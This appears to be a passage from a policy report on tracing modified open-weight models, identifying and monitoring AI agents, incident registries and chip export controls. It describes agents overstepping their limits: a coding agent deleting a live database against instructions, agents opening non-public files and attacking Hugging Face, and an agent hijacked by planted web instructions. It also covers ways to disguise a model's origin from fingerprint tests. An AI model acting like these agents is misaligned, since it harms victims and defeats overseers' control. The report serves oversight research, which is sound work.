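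Keeping the questions secret also causes practical problems. A developer who publicly accuses someone may have to reveal the questions, and other holders can then train the answers away. Each developer knows only its own questions, so a hub could check every upload only if all the developers cooperated.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to trace a model without planting anything in it. The test uses the order of the original model's training documents, which leaves traces in the outputs of that model and models derived from it. The test can also be applied to text alone, but this requires either a great deal of text or retraining several models. An outside auditor also needs the developer to disclose the training order. The paper suggests that a reluctant developer could disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

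### Comparing the weights directly

A tracker who has both models' files can do much better. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began training from the same random numbers.

Every model starts as random numbers, and each of its layers contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 17 of a derivative still resembles unit 17 of its parent. In an unrelated model, the closest match to unit 17 could be anywhere in the layer. One test of whether two models are related pairs every unit in one with its best match in the other and checks whether the pairs are in order. With only ten units, two unrelated models would produce a perfectly ordered pairing about once in 3.6 million (10!) attempts. Real layers are much larger, so the probability that unrelated models would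 match as closely as related ones do is often too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model derived from Llama 2 had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, which is more than a third of what Llama 2 itself received and about 2,500 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack on filtered models. Descent can evidently still be detected after far more training than any known safeguard withstands.

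The same experiment shows the risk of relying on behaviour to tell whether one model was made from another. Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2, but by one common measure, CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. Certain parts of a layer have to be shuffled together for the model to keep working, so this test matches the units twice, using a different part each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it worked as intended on 141 unrelated pairs, and it still identified a derivative after the researchers retrained any one of 32 blocks in its layers from scratch. They call an adversary who can do this "somewhat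 strong", which seems right, since a very determined one might retrain all 32.

*SELF* (2025), which computes a fingerprint from the weights, reports a similar result. In its tests, a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned specifically to disguise it remained recognisable, even when the training had damaged its performance so badly that it would be of little use to a thief.

Tests that compare models' weights have a large gap, because they can miss distillation, in which a person trains a new model to imitate another one's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues define it as independent. A behavioural fingerprint may catch it, since *The Shape of Ownership* found that an imitator can inherit the fingerprint if its training data overlap a little with the fingerprint's subject.

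### From pairs to a family tree

A test that finds two models related doesn't show which came first, or whether both were derived from the same parent. To draw a family tree, the tracker needs other evidence, such as upload dates or which parts of the models match. Zhu and colleagues, for example, could identify the layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B as a starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Merged models have several parents, so their ancestry often can't be drawn as a simple tree.

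A large hub cannot feasibly test every pair of models, since two million models form about two trillion pairs. Comparing each model with, say, 1,000 well-known base models would take about two billion tests. That is still a lot, but a hub could spread them over time by testing each model as it arrives.

*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds the largest family tree of models so far, using the records of all 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 rather than their weights. It extracts 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent from tags, model cards and repository names. In a sample of these links, about 94% agreed with the judgement of another AI model. However, the tree relies on what uploaders declare, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank. Tests on the weights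 could fill many of those blanks, and Hugging Face already has the weight files.

### Finding out what changed

Subtracting the original model's weights from a modified copy's gives billions of small differences that don't show what the modification does. Programmers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) points out that a weight update can't be broken down into named changes in this way. Anyone tracking modified versions therefore has to compare behaviour, for example by giving both models the same harmful requests and counting how often each refuses.

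A signed training record would show which model a modified version came from, so nobody would have to infer it. At each stage, the developer would record the hash of the starting model, the data and settings, and the hash of the result, then sign the entry with a private key. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so nobody could delete or reorder entries without breaking the chain. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* tested such a chain on changes to an agent's instructions and tools in a simulated lending business, and all 43,814 records passed the check. Passing the check shows that the log is intact, but not that its entries are true. Extending the idea to model weights is harder, and Xu and colleagues call such mechanisms "technically nascent".

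A signed record is designed to stop matching a model when its weights change, so whoever modifies the model has to add a new entry. Someone who strips a model's safeguards has no reason to do this. A missing record would be suspicious only if nearly every model from an honest developer had one, but developers often omit even basic information. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), developers declare the training datasets for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face.

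### How use restrictions disappear

Many developers attach licence terms to their models that forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware. When someone fine-tunes such a model, its abilities carry over, but the terms stay visible only if the new uploader repeats them. Xu and colleagues measured how often uploaders do this by following 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with visible restrictions on harmful use, through up to ten generations.

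The visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 generations. If the decline is smooth, about 59% of the children still show them, along with 35% of the grandchildren and 20% of the great-grandchildren.

Xu and colleagues also examined the broader question of whether public evidence is good enough to determine which terms apply to a model. The terms may be unclear because the model has no usable licence information, or because its information conflicts with gaps in the information for the models it derives from. They define the "governance horizon" as the generation at which the share of models whose terms can be determined drops below 20%. That happened at the seventh generation, where the share was 9%. The horizon was also the seventh generation with a 10% threshold, and the sixth with a 30% threshold.

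Only 38% of the direct children were decidable, so the word "horizon" wrongly suggests that an auditor could see clearly for six generations. The share rose above half in places between the second and fourth generations, then fell again. Most of the models are in the early generations, so the failure at the first step probably affects more of them than the collapse at the seventh.

Merging restricted models with unrestricted ones may make developers slightly more likely to drop the licence restrictions. They gave a permissive licence to 6.6% of merged models that had both kinds of parent, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. Xu and colleagues can't rule out other causes for the difference.

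Ordinary open-source software seems to keep its licence terms better than AI models do. In PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, licences also become looser over the first two steps but then level off. Each package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas developers who fine-tune a model need not name the model they started from. The measures for packages and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

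Xu and colleagues then simulated ways a hub could respond. If models with missing terms inherited them from their ancestors, the horizon did not move until the hub had applied this to at least half of those models, and it moved reliably only at nearly all of them, because many lines of descent have no terms to inherit. Requiring a declaration worked better. With a default of "restricted" where no ancestor had terms, the horizon rose to 8.5 generations on average when the hub enforced the rule on half the undocumented models, and to 19.8 at three quarters. But a default doesn't recover what the original developer wanted, and it would restrict some models whose makers meant to give them away freely.

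A legal obligation still applies when its notice is lost, but a company or regulator can no longer find out from public information that it exists. *Don't Trust the Label* found a similar loss along chains from dataset to model to application. Of the 87,639 chains with known licences at every stage, 37.5% dropped at least one kind of licence term.

A licence is therefore a reasonable way to instruct a careful company that builds directly on the original developer's model, but a poor way to reach anyone further down the chain. It does little to stop someone who means harm. Xu and colleagues suggest embedding the terms in the weights, among other remedies, but the marks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested would not survive much fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the hub keep a register of which models derive from which. This looks more reliable, particularly if the hub checks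 entries against the weights.

### What the hubs do

A hub can set rules for uploads, restrict who downloads a model, and remove it. Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how Hugging Face, the largest hub, uses these powers in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the online publication Transformer on 11 November. He reported that in July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

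Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A stripped model isn't necessarily designed for any of these, since its maker may only have wanted it to stop refusing. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Its uploader still offers another stripped GLM-5.3 under a less explicit name. Other uploaders still market models for attacks, and the creators of one such model claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed the one model and not the others, but the company did not answer.

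Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether Hugging Face is applying a rule or reacting to complaints. If it does judge models by their stated purpose, an uploader can comply by changing the description, which leaves the model just as dangerous and makes it harder to find.

A rule against all stripped models would be clearer, but it would also deny them to security researchers. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the most common way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving stripped models away on a mass scale.

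A milder measure is the gated download, which *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports for some models on Hugging Face. The copy of GLM-5.3 that remains on the hub with its safeguards removed also requires users to accept conditions before downloading it. But a gate offers the public little protection when the person who removed the safeguards also sets the conditions.

### Screening two million models

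A hub that searched systematically for stripped models would wrongly flag more models than it correctly caught, even with a good detector, because stripped models are rare. Xu and colleagues counted 2,142,823 models, and Stokel-Walker reported 6,500 stripped ones. With those figures, a detector that caught 95% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would catch about 6,200 stripped models and wrongly flag about 21,400 others.

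The detector finds 0.95 × 6,500 = 6,175 stripped models and misses 325. It also flags 0.01 × 2,136,323 = 21,363 unstripped models. That gives the hub about 27,500 flags, of which 22% are correct. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person more than two years. The two counts are nine months apart, and the hub has surely grown since the first, so the true share of correct flags is probably lower.

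| Other models wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21,363 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2,136 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 214 | 97% |

Catching the last 5% of stripped models would barely change these percentages. Whether the system is usable depends on the rate of false alarms, so three unmarked models are not enough to test a fingerprint.

Narrowing the search helps as much as a better detector. The hub could first use the weights to identify descendants of models powerful enough to worry about. If that left 50,000 models, 5,000 of them stripped, the original detector would flag 5,200 models, 91% of them correctly. The narrower search would miss stripped versions of weaker models, but those matter less.

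The example overstates the detector's usefulness in one respect, because uploaders had tagged all 6,500 models and anyone can find them with the search box. A detector is useful for finding stripped models that nobody has labelled, and no one knows how many of these exist. Their number would soon grow if hubs began removing every model tagged as stripped.

### Copies outside the hubs

Each of these methods needs a file, an answer or a piece of text to examine. If a company sells access to a stripped model over the web, like the one SC Media described, a tracker can at least query it. A tracker has nothing to examine when the model runs on a private server, or when one person hands another the file on a disk or sends it through an encrypted chat.

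Download counts are not enough to track copies of a model, because they don't show who kept the file or passed it on. Casper and colleagues note that decentralised use makes it hard even for researchers to learn how widely open-weight models have spread.

Investigators can detect a private copy mainly through what its owner does with it. If a gang removes a model's safeguards, runs it on its own machines and sends out fraudulent letters, investigators may have only the letters, so they can't compare weights or ask the model test questions. They would have to depend on a watermark in the text, which is the trace most easily lost when someone fine-tunes the model.

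## Identifying and monitoring agents while they run

A model on a private server gives investigators little to examine, but an agent has to interact with other people's computers to get anything done. When it buys goods, makes a call or opens an account, the shop, telephone company or bank that handles the request could ask who is responsible for it. An agent identifier is a checkable label that ties a running agent to a responsible person or organisation. Knowing which model file an agent uses isn't enough to establish who is responsible, because thousands of people can run the same file for different purposes.

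### What an identifier contains

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed three ways to learn who uses agents and for what: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. Activity logs let people investigate afterwards.

Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described what an identifier would contain. It assigns each ID to an instance, roughly one user's session with a model, because two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. The ID consists of a unique string and any information that would help people dealing with the agent, such as who runs it, its past incidents, and which other agents it created or came from. If a scam agent divides its work among many helper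 agents, an investigator who catches one helper can follow these links back to the original.

Existing labels only partly identify agents. A login token identifies an account at only one service, and an internet address can change or be shared by several people. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. Following an agent from a shop's systems to a bank's requires a global identifier.

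*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added identity binding, which means verifying someone's legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal action, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations.

An attacker could tamper with an agent's ID in transit, forge one in a reputable company's name, or copy a genuine ID onto another agent. Encrypted connections protect against tampering and digital signatures against forgery. Copying is harder to prevent because the copied ID is genuine, so the issuer has to bind the ID to each output of the agent it was issued for.

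### One agent from registration to revocation

Suppose the purchasing department that uses gpt-oss-120b to write to suppliers also lets its agent order office supplies. If someone combined the various proposals into one system, it might work like this:

1. The company proves its legal identity to a registry. The registry issues an identifier and records the agent's name, its base model and the person who answers for it.
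2. The company creates a private key, which its software uses to sign every request the agent sends. An auditor adds a certificate stating that a person approves all orders above $1,000.
3. The agent orders ten chairs for $900. The supplier's software checks the signature, looks up the identifier and finds that it is active and that a verified company stands behind it.
4. The company, the supplier and the bank each log the order together with the identifier.
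5. A month later, the agent reads a web page containing planted instructions and starts ordering laptops for a stranger's address. Two suppliers notice and report the incident to the registry and the company.
6. The registry marks the identifier as revoked and gives the time and the reason. Suppliers that check the registry refuse further orders.
7. The company stops the agent. Investigators use the logs to work out which page misled it and which orders to cancel.

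The registration step already exists on a small scale. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public profile, and its record lists the base model, its version and the human operator. For the revocation step, *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes states such as active, retired and revoked. Its prototype registry keeps the history in a log where entries can be added but not changed.

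A revoked agent can keep running. Revocation is only a notice to other people to stop accepting it, and they may not see the notice immediately. If a supplier updates its copy of the registry once an hour and the hijacked agent places an order every 30 seconds, up to 120 more orders can get through. The supplier could query the registry before every order, but then the registry's operator would learn about every purchase, and trade would stop whenever the registry failed. Pautsch and colleagues want a limit on how out of date a copy may be, but they don't say what it should be.

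This example favors identifiers because the company is honest and wants the agent stopped. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues consider a less helpful user, who sets up an agent to make scam calls through a telephone service. The police could trace him through the agent's ID, but they could also trace him by tracking internet addresses, so the ID might only save them time.

### Who vouches for an agent in current registries

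Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five registry designs.

| Registry | What it lists | What stands behind an entry |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Tools and data sources that agents can connect to | The publisher's GitHub login, plus proof of control over any web domain in the name |
| A2A Agent Cards | An agent's own description of its skills and address | The web certificate of the server that hosts the agent |
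| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Descriptions of agents' skills and requirements | A digital signature and a hash of the record |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents within an organisation | The organisation's own directory and access rules |
| NANDA Index | Facts about an agent | Signed credentials that support each claim |

Most of these checks show that a publisher controls an account, a website or a key. That makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company, but a fraudster can also open an account and buy a domain. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a legal registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person. That person's authority over the agent could be checked and withdrawn while the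 agent acts. They want organisations to admit only registered agents. They say the design still needs a full specification, legislation and testing.

Common standards for identifying agents are also missing. In March, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that the use of agent identifiers was not yet standardised or mature. In August, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that controls depend on. Without common standards, an agent may need a different label for every service it visits.

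### What a modified agent can do with its label

Identifying agents depends on the cooperation of the people who run them. Someone who runs a modified agent on their own machine can leave out the identifier or use a stolen or borrowed one. They can also register the agent honestly and modify it later.

The purchasing department in the earlier example could register its agent with the safeguards intact and then replace the model with a modified version that lacks them. The agent's signature would still be valid, because it shows only that someone with the company's key sent the request. Chan and colleagues recommend that a fine-tuned model get a new system identifier with a link to the old one. A provider that sells fine-tuning can do this automatically, but a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to volunteer the information.

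*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that software attestation, in which a computer produces signed evidence of the software it is running, may help. A supplier could compare the evidence with the registered version, which would detect a swapped model if the supplier trusts the hardware and requires the check. Attestation wouldn't identify an agent whose operator never registered.

Even after a model has changed, a valid ID can identify someone who can be held responsible for it. That should deter a company with a reputation and money to lose, but it does little against a criminal who registers through a shell company. If the criminal steals an ID instead, the evidence points to its innocent owner, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

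Many agents may never have a registered identity. People can install OpenClaw, which is open-source agent software, and run it without telling a registry, so there is no central record of how many copies are running. In early 2024, Chan and colleagues thought that companies serving agents to customers probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because only such companies offered the most capable models. This reason is weaker now that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. But a person who connects open-source agent software to a hosted model still leaves traces with the model's provider.

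Unmanaged use is a problem inside organisations too. Participants in NIST's workshops said they couldn't tell which AI systems staff were using on personal devices. Blycha and colleagues believe most organisations now have unapproved agents in use, but give no figures.

### Refusing agents that do not identify themselves

Services can put pressure on people who won't give their agents identifiers. A bank can refuse a large transfer from an agent without one, and a telephone company can refuse to connect its calls. Like cancelling an agent's credentials, this works whichever model the agent runs on. Chan and colleagues also suggest that cloud providers ask the operators of very large deployments for proof that they use measures such as identifiers. This depends on providers knowing their customers.

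A service can restrict unidentified agents without banning them. Suppose a messaging company limits accounts without an identifier to 20 messages a day. A fraudster who wants to send 10,000 a day needs 500 accounts, while someone whose agent sends a few reminders is unaffected. The limit won't stop the fraudster if accounts are easy to create. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using multiple fake accounts to stream music he had generated.

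An agent can also pretend to be a person. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, are already unreliable, and Chan and colleagues expect agents to get better at using websites designed for people. A service could ask its human customers for identification too, but then controlling agents would inconvenience everyone. A milder option is a separate interface for agents, which honest operators would have a reason to use because it is faster and allows more requests than the ordinary website. The service could close this interface during an attack without interrupting its human customers.

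Identifying and monitoring agents takes away some privacy. Even if an identifier reveals no name, the times and details of an agent's actions can show whose it is. If an agent keeps the same identifier for months, the services it visits can build a profile of its user, much as they can with advertising cookies. Attackers could use leaked records to pick out agents worth hijacking, and a government could force an identifier's issuer to reveal the user's name. People with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers, would be at greater risk.

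**Exclusion** would mostly affect people who run their own agents. If services accept only agents from a few approved companies, a user may have to choose between an approved agent that doesn't suit them and no agent at all. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of someone who needs an agent that works in a language the approved companies neglect. People in this position are also among those who gain most from open weights.

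Services and users would also **depend on whoever issues the credentials**. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the sites with most to hide had most to gain from being certified. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, is a better precedent. A similar body could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents. This would reduce exclusion, but a certificate issued automatically to anyone who asks is little evidence that the holder is honest.

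In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, concentrated on services that let agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use them. Those services are a sensible place to start because fraud does the most damage through payments and calls, and banks already have to identify their customers. But there seems to be little reason for a bank to let an unidentified agent make a large transfer, since the people the rule is meant to stop would use that exception.

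### Why deployed systems are hard to monitor

An identifier shows whom to contact about an agent, but somebody first has to notice that the agent has done something wrong. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds according to what people want to know:

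- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides a steady service
- whether people can understand it and get good results from it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules
- what effects it has on society at large

Someone looking for harmful agents is mainly interested in security, but a single log may have to serve other purposes too. Workshop participants complained that they often didn't know what to measure, how to measure it, or what to do when they found something odd. They were also unsure where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

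Information about a running agent is split among several companies. A model's developer may see the requests sent to the model but not what happens inside the company that built a product on it. That company sees its own agent, and a bank sees only the payment. Combining these records would show more of what the agent did, but logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and some contracts with business customers also prohibit sharing. Rao and colleagues cite work pointing to the lack of a central body to receive reports of serious flaws. Without one, several victims of the same agent could each report it without anyone connecting the reports.

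Agents also act too fast for people to read every action of a large group, so automated monitors have to do most of the monitoring. Chan and colleagues think such monitors are best at enforcing clear rules, such as a spending limit. They are weaker against harm that appears only when many actions are combined. For example, a thousand agents moving money between accounts at once may be a fraud or the start of a market crash, even if each transfer is ordinary on its own. A monitor can detect this only if it can link agents that belong together, which is another use for identifiers.

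Rao and colleagues collected opinions and tested no monitoring methods, so their report shows which problems practitioners recognise but not how serious each one is. The workshops took place more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026. When it released the report, NIST (2026) still listed how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks among the open questions.

### What incident registries can count

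Other operators can at least learn from agent incidents that become public. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and a permanent number. The registry separates harm that someone suffered from harm that a researcher showed to be possible.

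| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported responsibly to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm. This share depends partly on what gets published, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. If researchers published another 200 demonstrations that harmed nobody, the share would drop to 27% although agents had become no safer. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many failures went unreported. The share also depends on which sources are included. Among records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involve actual harm, but this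 rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to find. They found that 92 of the registry's records involve no attacker. In one of these, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. An operator who watches only for outside attacks would miss failures like this.

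### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show how slow detection can be even when the developer holds all the controls.

| | Medicare files | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent opened non-public files on 18 June | Agents attacked the company's systems on 11–13 July |
| When OpenAI learned its agents were responsible | August | 20 July |
| Time since the event began | 44 to 74 days | 9 days |

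The files belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of those days, so faster detection alone would not have removed the whole delay.

In the second case, the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part, but the scale of the attack did not make it obvious to OpenAI.

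A checkable label on the agents' traffic might have let Hugging Face call OpenAI on the first day. An agent that is breaking into a system can't be relied on to attach one, but a developer could add labels automatically at the edge of its own network, where the agents can't remove them, although this would cover only traffic that leaves by the expected route. Some products also place containment controls outside the agent's reach. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that NVIDIA announced in September 2026, which uses separate hardware to isolate an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. It protects outsiders only if the agent's operator installs it.

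Long delays also limit what investigators can find. Some business customers pay for hosted models on the condition that the provider keeps no logs, though Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's version of this arrangement kept logs for 72 hours. An investigator who heard about an event nine days or six weeks later would find those records gone. Keeping logs for months would help, but providers would then store far more of what innocent customers do.

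On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

Two incidents are too few to establish a typical detection delay, and both are known only because someone eventually noticed them. A modified agent on a private machine could go undetected for longer because its operator may intend the harm, which would leave the victim to discover the intrusion alone.

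## Checking who gets the computing power

Even an unregistered agent needs chips to run on, so a government that controlled who could get them might stop a harmful system without knowing which model file it uses or who is behind it. Such controls could realistically slow down someone who wants to build a leading model. They do much less to stop someone from downloading a finished model and modifying it, because that takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to build one.

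### Why chips are a natural control point

Unlike a model's weights, which anyone can copy, chips have to be made in a factory. A handful of companies, led by Nvidia, design the chips that train leading models, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Those factories depend on machines from a few suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training a leading model also takes many thousands of advanced chips. They think this probably makes such projects easy for other countries to see, but warn that this could change.

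In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to uranium, which governments controlled to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and using location features in the chips.

The comparison works less well once someone publishes a model's weights. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but one developer's chips can produce a model that millions of people download. Chip controls may keep a terrorist group from training such a model, but they make it harder for the group to use a downloaded copy only if running it also takes scarce hardware.

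### From controlling sales to controlling rentals

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A year later it extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, without saying whether renting chips counted. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips then rented time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's top importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

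The Commerce Department responded on 19 November 2026 with a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries. A supplier that knows its chips will go to such a data centre now needs a licence.

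National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule requires a supplier to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that later goes over the limit then needs a licence. The Bureau considers illegal onward shipment more likely in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so chips bound for those countries also need a licence unless they are for an American company.

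The legal basis for controlling rentals is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had advised that renting out computing power fell outside export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies. Yet it had also asked Congress for a law giving it this power, which would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power.

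Most of the other American measures were still bills in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* (ABP Live) gives the status of the Remote Access Security Act, and *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) gives that of the Cloud Security Act.

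| Measure | Main effect | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Licences and customer checks for large rentals to restricted companies | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on exported chips | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and limits on remote access | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
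| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power to control rented computing | The House passed it in January; the Senate had not |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud providers may report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June |
| EU AI Act | Developers notify the European Commission when training passes 10^25 operations | In force |

The November 2026 rule also removed an export control on certain model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, but nobody had enforced it.

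### Checking where a chip is

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the equipment to a service run by Nvidia.

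The software judges location partly by how long signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. Slow networks can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem nearer as long as the reply comes from that chip. A cryptographic signature made by the chip can prevent another machine from answering in its place.

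Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify the building a chip is in. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer in another country can rent it over the internet.

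The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software makes his account more believable.

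The bill would let the Commerce Department choose between signals, facility inspections and statements from companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises a March version for requiring only "periodic" inspections, since an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

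### How little computing a modification takes

All these measures work best against projects that need a lot of chips. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token. In many large models, they are a small part of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

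Fine-tuning a model with 49 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6), or about 3 × 10^19 operations. This is about 1/340,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25. One H100 could do that many operations in about 20 hours at 40% of its top speed, or in three and a half days at 10%.

The table compares this with other jobs. It assumes that every chip runs like an H100 at 40% of its top speed and costs $2 an hour, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. The last column shows how long each job would take on 750 such chips, the most that a data centre can rent to restricted companies without a licence under the new American rule. This column is only meant to show scale, since nobody would spread a small job over so many chips.

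| Job | Operations | Times below 10^25 | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on a filtered model | 1.3 × 10^19 | 790,000 | 42 seconds |
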